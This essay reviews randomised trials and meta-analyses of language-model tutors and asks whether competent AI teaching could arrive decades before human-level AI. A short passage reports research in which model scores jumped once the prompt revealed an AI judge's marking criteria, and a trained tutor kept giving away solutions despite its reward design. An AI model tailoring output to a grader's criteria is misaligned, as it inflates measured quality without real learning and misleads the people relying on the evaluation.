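The strongest result for an AI tutor without a teacher present comes from *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025). Kestin and colleagues divided 194 Harvard students into two groups. One group learned about surface tension from the AI tutor, PS2 Pal, while the other had a class on it. The following week, the groups swapped methods for a lesson on fluid flow. Because every student was taught both ways, the result is less likely to be due to one group being better at physics.

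The class was a strong comparison. In "active learning", students work on problems together and get feedback from experienced instructors, and co-author Kelly Miller told the Harvard Gazette that this course was already "very, very well taught". The students still learned about twice as much from the AI lesson, usually in less time. The estimated effect was 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations.

Favourable conditions partly explain why the result is so striking. Harvard students generally want to learn physics and know how to study, and they were tested straight after the lesson on exactly what it had taught. Each student had only one lesson with the AI. Kestin and colleagues claim an advantage only for students' first substantial introduction to difficult material. They suggest that students could start new topics with an AI at home, then use class time for harder problems and group projects,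 which would still need a teacher.

### Trials with a teacher or tutor in charge

Most of the encouraging results from schools come from programmes run by people. In Edo State, Nigeria, teachers led about 800 secondary-school pupils through after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which used GPT-4 (Vota, 2025). *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti et al., 2025) found an effect of 0.31 after six weeks, but the test also covered AI and digital skills, which pupils would naturally pick up in a programme that used AI. Contractor and Reyes report effects of 0.24 on English alone and 0.21 on the school's regular exam.

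The exam result is the most persuasive part of the trial, because the exam wasn't designed around the programme. The trial's main weakness is that pupils in the programme got six weeks of extra lessons with a teacher and the comparison group did not, so some of the gain could have come from the extra English teaching.

Google and the education consultancy Fab AI avoided this problem in Sierra Leone by using the AI during normal lessons. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), they report on 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. They randomly chose half the classes in each school and year group to use Gemini's Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced a topic, pairs of pupils worked on it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it.

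An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google and Fab AI also describe the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, but that figure is large mainly because scores in poorer countries usually rise very little in a year.

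Pupils used the AI far more than Google had expected. The sessions were part of their timetable, and 69% of pupils completed the requested 12 hours. Over three-quarters of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions, and about 2% contained a direct solution.

However, the stronger pupils gained more. If the reported trend is a straight line, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started equally far below gained about 0.06. Teachers said that some pupils struggled with reading and with using computers. An AI that communicates mostly in text is least useful to pupils who read badly, who probably need a tutor most.

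Two other trials added AI to live tutoring by people. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) describes a system that suggests several replies to the human tutor when a pupil gets stuck. The tutor can choose or edit one, and the AI never talks to pupils. In a trial of about two months with 900 tutors and 1,800 American school pupils, those whose tutors had the system were 4 percentage points more likely to master a mathematics topic. The gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The AI's suggestions seem to have supplied some of what good tutors already knew. A weakness of the trial is that it measured mastery with a short test at the end of a session. One of the researchers also worked part-time for the tutoring company.

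*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in which Google and the British company Eedi gave the AI a larger role. When any of the 165 secondary-school pupils made a mistake on Eedi's mathematics platform, they got either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google had trained for teaching. When it was LearnLM, a human tutor checked each of its draft replies before the pupil saw it.

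In a trial with 165 pupils, those who had worked with supervised LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems on the next topic than those who had worked with human tutors alone, according to Google Cloud. Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* reports that the supervisors found factual errors in only 0.1% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages. With so few pupils, the difference could easily be luck, so it's safer to conclude that supervised LearnLM did about as well as human tutors in short text chats. The trial can't show how it would have done unsupervised.

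### The main results

Effects in the table below are in standard deviations unless marked as percentage points. "Bounded subject" means raising scores on limited material, the least demanding form of competent teaching.

| Trial | Pupils, subject and length | Compared with | Effect | Test without AI? | Did a person supervise? | Teaching tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Nearly 1,000 in Turkey; mathematics; four sessions | Practice without AI | −0.19 | Yes | In ordinary classes | Bounded subject |
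| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Same trial | Practice without AI | −0.01 | Yes | In ordinary classes | Bounded subject |
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 Harvard students; physics; one AI lesson each | Active-learning class | 0.73 to 1.3 | Yes | No | Bounded subject |
| De Simone and colleagues | About 800 in Nigeria; English; six weeks | No extra lessons | 0.24 (English), 0.21 (school exam) | Yes | Teachers led sessions | Bounded subject |
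| *Tutor CoPilot* | 1,800 in the US; mathematics; two months | Human tutors without AI | 4 points | Yes | Tutors did the teaching | Bounded subject, taught by people |
| Google and Eedi | 165 in the UK; mathematics; short chats | Human tutors | 5.5 points | Yes | Tutors checked every message | Bounded subject |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 in Sierra Leone; mathematics; eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | 0.26 | Yes | Teachers led lessons | Bounded subject |
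| Contractor and Reyes | 211 US students; technical topics; 35 minutes | Same task without AI | 0.21 after a week | Yes | No tutor or teacher | Bounded subject |

### Averages across many trials

*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is the most current meta-analysis. It covers mathematics and is updated every two months. The November version combines the results of 37 studies with 6,061 participants and finds an average effect of 0.52, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.72.

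That average is twice the effect in Sierra Leone, and there are good reasons to think it is too high for ordinary schools. In 17 of the 37 studies, the researchers did not assign pupils or classes at random. In studies that randomised individual pupils, the estimated effect was 0.35. Strohmaier and colleagues also estimate how the effect grows with the number of hours $h$ that pupils spend in the programme:

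$$\text{effect} \approx 0.39 + 0.14\log_2 h$$

For the 15 hours that pupils in Sierra Leone averaged, this formula gives 0.94. The effect in Google's trial was about a quarter of that, on a test written by outsiders. A more likely explanation than worse teaching is that many of the other studies used tests closer to what pupils had practised.

The average effect of AI was largest, at 0.68, when both groups of pupils had a teacher and only one group also had AI. It was 0.21 when neither group had a teacher, and 0.09 when only the comparison group had one.

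In the studies behind the 0.09, an effect of zero would mean that pupils learned as much from the AI as from the teacher, so the low figure doesn't show that AI hardly works without a teacher. An effect of 0.09 would be remarkable if it were reliable, but it comes from just four studies and its interval runs from −0.35 to 0.52, so the AI could be clearly worse than a teacher or clearly better.

Other meta-analyses deserve less trust. One of the most cited, published by Wang and Fan in 2025, reported large benefits from ChatGPT, but the journal retracted it in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis. O'Neill examined 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious problems in all of them, according to Strohmaier and colleagues. They also cite a review of science and mathematics teaching by Boolzen and colleagues, in which the average effect fell to 0.08 after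 correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Strohmaier and colleagues found no clear sign of this bias in their own data, but they dropped one study after learning that it had used another group's data without saying so.

### Short trials, friendly tests and weak comparisons

Most of these trials lasted between half an hour and two months, and pupils may work harder on anything new. Teachers in Sierra Leone said that pupils rushed to class for the Gemini sessions and asked for more time, but nobody knows whether that enthusiasm would last two years. Short trials can also understate a tutor's effect, since the older Cognitive Tutor course had a measurable effect only in its second year.

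Researchers also rarely check whether the learning lasts. Only three of the 37 studies in *LLAMA LIMA* included a delayed test. Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 tutoring studies and found that only 34 measured any effect on learners or their work. Even fewer tested whether pupils could apply what they had learned elsewhere.

As with older tutoring software, effects tend to shrink when someone outside the trial writes the test. In a Chinese trial covered by Contractor and Reyes's review, tenth-graders received AI feedback on their physics homework for five weeks. The effects on the ordinary end-of-term exam were 0.03 to 0.21 standard deviations, and none was clearly different from zero. This result and those from the school exam in Nigeria and the outside test in Sierra Leone suggest that a well-run AI programme raises scores on a broad test by between zero and a quarter of a standard deviation.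 Cognitive Tutor, which did not use a language model, had an effect near the top of that range.

That comparison matters because few trials test whether language models improve on what schools already had. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* argues that they need to beat not only human tutors but also textbooks and older tutoring software, which contain almost no errors. It also argues that good sets of questions teach more than explanations do, although language models are best at explanations. The NUMI trial compared AI directly with older software and found at most a small advantage for AI. Adak and colleagues describe another experiment in which pupils found an AI lesson more engaging than reading the material but didn't learn significantly more in the short term.

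Some trials also lost many participants. In Munich, researchers randomised 452 students and analysed 275. In Sierra Leone, the final analysis included 1,423 of the 1,763 pupils. If weaker or less interested pupils dropped out of one group more often than the other, the comparison would be unfair.

Google sells the product tested in two of the most favourable trials, and it helped to run both. It registered the Sierra Leone trial in advance and paid outsiders to write the test, which addresses the most obvious ways to bias a result. Independent trials would still be more convincing.

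### Young children and whole courses

Trials give reasonable evidence that a language-model tutor can raise older pupils' scores in a bounded subject, especially when a teacher runs the lesson. There is much less evidence about young children. None of the 14 trials in Contractor and Reyes's review included a child under ten. In the trial with the youngest learners, aged 10 to 17, beginners used an AI that wrote computer code. It improved their work during training by 1.67 standard deviations, a very large effect, but made no difference on a test immediately afterwards. A week later, they may have been slightly ahead on one kind of task.

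*LLAMA LIMA* seems to contradict this, because its average effect for children in primary school or younger is 0.83, the highest of any age group. But that figure comes from 12 studies, and most studies in the analysis had a teacher in both groups. In some, adults used the AI to prepare lessons, and children may never have talked to it. All 37 studies involved text, which is little use to a five-year-old who can't read. A tutor for such a child would have to talk and listen, and no trial described here tested one that did so without a teacher. The tablets that taught some Tanzanian children to read used older software.

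There is no evidence that a language-model tutor can take a pupil through a whole course as well as a good human tutor. The longest trials compare one AI tutor with another. Chung and colleagues studied a five-month Python course at a high school, where all the pupils had an AI tutor. One group got exercises whose order and difficulty the tutor adjusted to each pupil, while the other group all got the same sequence. The first group did better in the final exam, which pupils took without AI. Choosing what a pupil should do next seems to matter, as Suppes suspected in the 1960s, but the trial can't show how either AI tutor would compare with a human one.

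No trial has tested whether AI can do a teacher's entire job. In the trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, teachers planned the lessons, kept order and got pupils to take part. Google and Fab AI say the teachers' contribution was as essential as the AI's.

Larger trials are under way. Eedi and Google DeepMind have started one with 1,525 pupils in ten British schools, according to Eedi's *Launched*. It will last twelve weeks, about a third of a school year, and will assess pupils with an outside company's test.

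## Whether the two dates can still lie decades apart

If AI teaches well decades before it matches people at everything, there must be a long gap between two dates:

$$\text{gap} = \text{date of human-level AI} - \text{date of competent teaching}$$

Russell said in 2023 that AI might deliver a good education to every child by the end of the decade, so 2030 is a reasonable date to start from. Forecasts for human-level AI range from 2028 to 2099.

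### How large the gap could be

The table subtracts 2030 from four of those dates, then subtracts 2040 to show the gap under a much stricter standard, that AI can do a teacher's entire job. The surveys didn't cover when AI will meet that standard, so 2040 is only an example.

| Date of human-level AI | Where the date comes from | Gap if AI teaches well by 2030 | Gap if it takes until 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
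| 2028 | Short forecasts, such as Hassabis's | −2 years | −12 years |
| 2042 | AI Impacts' latest survey, "every task" | 12 years | 2 years |
| 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 20 years | 10 years |
| 2099 | Russell in 2019, for superintelligent AI | 69 years | 59 years |

The gap depends most on when human-level AI arrives. Moving that date from 2028 to 2099 lengthens the gap by 71 years, while the stricter standard of teaching shortens it by only ten. But 2099 is Russell's old figure, which he no longer seems to hold. Without it, the dates for human-level AI are only 22 years apart.

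The dates for teaching can differ by more than that. If competent teaching only means raising scores in a bounded subject, Cognitive Tutor had done it by 2014, 26 years before the 2040 date under the hardest standard. With AI Impacts' date of 2042 for human-level AI, the gap is 28 years by the easiest standard and two by the hardest. So without the 2099 figure, people who disagree about the gap may mostly be disagreeing about what counts as teaching.

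Part of the gap may also come from physical work, which AI Impacts' "every task" includes but tutoring algebra doesn't require. If robotics delays human-level AI until 2042, AI could match people at all intellectual work, including teaching, years earlier.

### Why human-level AI must be able to teach

The negative gaps in the table can't be gaps in ability if human-level AI has to match people in every occupation, because teaching is an occupation. Let $T$ be the date when AI can teach, and $T_2, \ldots, T_n$ the dates when it can do each of the other jobs. Human-level AI arrives with the last of them:

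$$H = \max(T, T_2, \ldots, T_n) \geq T$$

Anyone who uses this definition and expects human-level AI in 2028 must therefore also expect AI to be able to teach by then. The gap is −2 years because Russell's forecast was about *delivering* education to every child, which also takes devices, money and willing schools. Some early forecasts also use looser definitions, such as Metaculus's "weakly general AI", which doesn't have to be able to teach anyone.

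The definition fixes the order of the two dates but not how far apart they are. The gap is zero if teaching is the last job that machines learn, and 69 years if they can teach by 2030 but take until 2099 to learn one other job.

The exceptions in AI Impacts' and the Forecasting Research Institute's definitions weaken even the conclusion about the order of the two dates. A system could meet either definition and still not give a child what only another person can, so AI that teaches in that full sense could arrive after human-level AI, or never.

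### How a general model becomes a tutor

Companies no longer build tutors separately from general AI, which weakens the argument for a gap of decades. That argument is easiest to accept when the two are separate, because a company that spends years writing rules for a fractions program learns almost nothing about how to run an airline. Adak and colleagues contrast AutoTutor, an early conversational system whose developers had to write every teaching rule by hand, with today's tutors, which a developer can make from a general model with a single prompt.

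ChatGPT's study mode is a simple example. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), it runs on instructions that the company wrote with teachers and other education experts. They tell the model to encourage students to take part, to avoid overloading them and to give useful feedback. Students can switch back to the ordinary chatbot in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI chose instructions because they are quick to change, although it accepted that the model would sometimes behave inconsistently. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

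Google has gone further with LearnLM, its version of Gemini for teaching. The technical report *LearnLM* (2024) describes how Google's team trained it:

1. The team collected example conversations and put an instruction at the start of each, describing the teaching in that conversation. The model learned to write the tutor's replies. Vague instructions did harm, because the model learned to ignore them.
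2. Human raters judged how well the model's replies followed such instructions, and the team used the ratings to train a second model that scores replies.
3. The team then used reinforcement learning to steer the tutor towards replies with high scores. This worked considerably better than the example conversations alone.

To make LearnLM, the team mixed the teaching data into Gemini's normal training instead of adding it at the end, so that the model would learn to teach without forgetting how to reason or interpret images. Education experts then read conversations between the models and tutors playing pupils. On a scale of how strongly they preferred one model to another, the experts favoured LearnLM by 13% over the Gemini model it came from and by 31% over GPT-4o.

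By May 2025, Google had put LearnLM's teaching abilities into the main Gemini models, according to *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). The same model could write software and tutor a child. In Google's own blind test, experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's tutoring to that of its rivals in 73% of the comparisons that had a winner. The educators who played the pupils found one version of ChatGPT just as helpful, though one said they would have loved it as a lazy student but, as a tutor, thought it was "not good at all."

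In *LearnLM*, Google explains why it does not train a separate model for each educational product. Such a model can work well for a while, but it is expensive to maintain and soon falls behind because general models improve so quickly. If that is right, most AI tutors will keep depending on the general models available at the time.

### How much teaching skill needs its own training

General models still need some help to become good tutors, and it may be cheap. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained tutors from Qwen, a family of general models that anyone can download. Each tutor practised on a simulated pupil, a small language model that makes genuine mistakes in mathematics. After the conversation, the simulated pupil tried a similar problem and could see only what it had written itself, with the tutor's words hidden. The tutor's reward depended on how much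 of the possible improvement the pupil had made:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that the pupil gets right. If $p$ rises from 0.40 to 0.58, the gain is 0.18 out of a possible 0.60, or 0.3, which is about what the best tutor achieved.

Hiding the tutor's words made it pointless to give away answers, as intended. The smallest tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, and the simulated pupil improved about as much as before. The 61% rate fell to 31% only when the researchers also penalised the tutor for false statements and for giving away solutions.

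The training helped small models most. An automatic judge compared the tutors' replies with those of human teachers at the same point in real lessons. It preferred the smallest model's replies 30% of the time before training and 78% afterwards. Some of that improvement may just be learning to answer, because before training the model often sent the simulated pupil no visible reply. The largest model went from 82% to 89%, so it was already good at this test without special training in teaching.

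The strongest general models may be able to teach well with instructions alone. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 out of 1 in simulated lessons for pushing pupils to reason rigorously, about the same as the largest trained tutor. When the prompt explained how the judge would mark the lesson, Claude's score rose to 0.92 and the trained tutor's to only 0.67. Because the prompt revealed the marking criteria and both the pupil and the judge were AI models, the higher scores don't show that children would learn more. But Claude could evidently do most of what the judge rewarded and hadn't been doing it with the plain prompt.

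### Whether a good tutor means human-level AI is near

Since tutors are general models, the two dates should move together to some extent. A discovery that helps models reason will probably improve tutors too, and a long pause in training would delay both dates. A tutor's success should therefore affect forecasts of human-level AI.

Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive within ten years or much later. If it is near, she sees a 90% chance that a good tutor for whole courses will exist by 2030. If it is far off, she sees a 50% chance. When such a tutor appears, her chance that human-level AI is near should rise from 50% to

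$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 64\%$$

If no such tutor appears by 2030, the chance falls to about 17%, so on these numbers she would learn more from a failure than from a success. For a tutor with hand-written rules, like Cognitive Tutor, she might have given the same probability in both cases and had no reason to change her mind.

The 90% and 50% are made up, and the real link could be weaker or stronger. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) supports a fairly strong link. When people and models responded to the same pupils' mistakes, the better models came close to expert human tutors in rated quality, while a weak model, Phi-3, was more like a novice. In *CSTutorBench* (2026), which tests small models as tutors for beginners' programming, two general Qwen models scored 79% and 78%, while a Qwen model specialised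 in writing code scored 52%. Specialising in code seems to have made that model worse at teaching programming.

However, *CSTutorBench* also concludes that a model's size and its place on general leaderboards are poor guides to how well it tutors. That fits the TutorBench results, in which most companies' newer models were much better at other work but hardly better at tutoring. A plausible explanation is that a tutor needs a fairly capable general model, but past that level, training in how to teach helps more than further general ability. If so, a good AI tutor would show that general models had passed that level, but not that they were close to matching people at everything.

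A gap of decades is then still possible, but only if general models become good teachers soon and take decades longer to learn the rest. Learning physical work could take that long, and so could becoming reliable in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences.

A gap of decades is harder to imagine if teaching means managing a pupil's progress over a year. The largest tutor trained by Macina and colleagues completely stopped asking pupils to work on their own. Each practice conversation covered one problem, so training never rewarded the tutor for making a pupil more independent later. Planning for results months away is also one of the main abilities general AI still lacks, and a model that learned to do it for pupils could probably do it in many other jobs.

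### Whether tutoring fits Drexler's services view

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents a more general version of the idea that specialised AI comes first, which Drexler calls Comprehensive AI Services. He argues that AI research consists of tasks, which AI can take over one at a time. As it does, companies can develop new AI services faster, until the services together cover practically everything people want done, including developing further services. Drexler counts the whole collection as general intelligence, and he rejects the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Because no single service needs to be a general agent, he expects high-level services to come before such agents.

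Drexler's favourite example is translation. The job is limited to turning one text into another, but a translator benefits from knowing about psychology, history and chemistry. A service can therefore draw on broad knowledge to do a narrow job. This is a good reply to critics who say that a fractions tutor has to understand football penalties and older brothers, because the tutor can use that knowledge and still teach only fractions.

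Hanson noted in his review on Overcoming Bias that Russell hadn't cited Drexler. Russell and Drexler had similar expectations about specialised systems, but Drexler gave a much more detailed account of how general ability might grow out of them.

Critics doubt that services would be enough for everyone. Drexler saw no compelling value in a general agent, but someone who wants to get rich might greatly value one that could earn money with hardly any supervision. A collection of services would still need a business to put it to use.

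Drexler himself supplied the most damaging evidence in a 2023 update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single general technology, the language model, could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had assumed and that people would probably build them. But he argued that "generality facilitates specialization", because companies adapt general models to particular jobs, and so he still considered the services view a good description of how people use AI.

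Tutoring fits this revised view well, since OpenAI made study mode, a specialised service, from a general model. But the revision removes much of the reason to expect a long gap. In the 2019 version, developers could build a teaching service while general ability was still far away, whereas in the 2023 version the general technology comes first and the tutor is one of its uses. That technology can still fall well short of human level, so a gap remains possible, but specialisation alone no longer explains why it would last decades.

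Tutoring a pupil through a whole course also fits the idea of a service less naturally than translation does. A translator can forget each text after finishing it, while a tutor has to remember the pupil, keep to a plan for months and sometimes change how the pupil spends her evenings. Developers might still build a tutor from separate parts, with one program estimating what the pupil knows, another choosing exercises, and a language model talking to her. The Python course in which software adjusted the order and difficulty of the exercises is a promising example.

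Such combinations are rare so far. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, only 20 involved an explicit model of what the learner knew. Just nine used such a model to choose the tutor's next action, had a clear teaching strategy and measured a result for the learner or the task. If good whole-course tutors mostly need better combinations of existing parts, they could arrive without much further progress towards human-level AI, and the gap between the two dates could still be long.

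### Why schools may adopt AI teachers late

Students have taken up AI very quickly. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) reports a RAND survey in which the share of American students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026) reports that RAND also found 53% of teachers of core subjects were using AI for schoolwork or instruction by 2025.

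Those figures include every use of AI, from asking for an explanation to copying an answer, so they show little about how many pupils have an AI teacher. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* reports that only about 30% of students in the survey said their school had a schoolwide policy on AI. Adak and colleagues say tutoring products such as Khanmigo reach millions of students, but that figure counts students who have access, and most pupils with access to Khanmigo don't engage with it.

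England has one of the more definite plans. The government wants AI tutoring tools to be available to schools by the end of 2027, and says they could support up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils. It offered up to eight organisations £300,000 each to design and test the tools, according to *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. Education minister Olivia Bailey said getting the tools right mattered as much as moving quickly. Kenney (2026) reports in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* that a professional body for tutors fears the tools will lack human oversight.

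Other countries are also trying AI in schools on very different scales:

- In Sikkim, in north-eastern India, 71 government schools are introducing hour-long practice sessions for children in Classes 3 to 5. The software listens to them read and adjusts the exercises, but some schools lack the necessary equipment, according to ABP Live's *Sikkim Introduces AI-Powered Learning In 71 Government Schools*.
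- Nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities have binding plans for AI in education, in a system with almost 200 million pupils. Much of this teaches children *about* AI. Shanghai, for instance, requires at least 30 hours of it a year in each grade, according to The Business Times' *Inside China’s drive to build an AI-native generation*.
- GEMS Education, a private school company, plans to open a programme in 2027 in which a learning platform tracks pupils' progress and teachers, renamed "human mentors", step in when needed, according to Tes' *GEMS plans AI-led learning in schools from 2027* (2026).

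Only the GEMS programme comes close to putting AI in charge of teaching. Everywhere else, schools are adding AI to lessons that people run.

School systems also change slowly for reasons that have little to do with AI. In 2026, the British government said it would publish a new national curriculum for England in summer 2027, after a consultation. Schools are due to start teaching it in September 2028, and new versions of the GCSE exams that pupils take at 16 will follow in stages from September 2029, according to ITPro's *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul*. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, that length will double about eight times before the first new GCSE begins.

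A long delay in adoption could reverse the order of the two dates. Suppose AI can teach well by 2030 but most schools don't allow it for another fifteen years. They would start using it in 2045, three years after AI Impacts' date for human-level AI, even though AI could teach well twelve years before that date. This wouldn't refute Russell's view that the ability comes early. AI Impacts' date is for when machines *could* do every task, so it should be compared with the date when they could teach. Hospitals and law firms may also be slow to adopt human-level AI.

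Schools also have a good reason to wait, because nobody yet knows how years of AI teaching affect a child. Kenney (2026) reports in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning* that the government's preferred research body in England has set up a £2.5 million fund to fill what it calls an "urgent evidence gap" about AI's effects on learning. More money can pay for more trials, but it can't shorten the years needed to see long-term effects. A five-year-old who started in an AI-led school in 2027 would turn eighteen in 2040, when the AI that first taught her would be thirteen years out of date.
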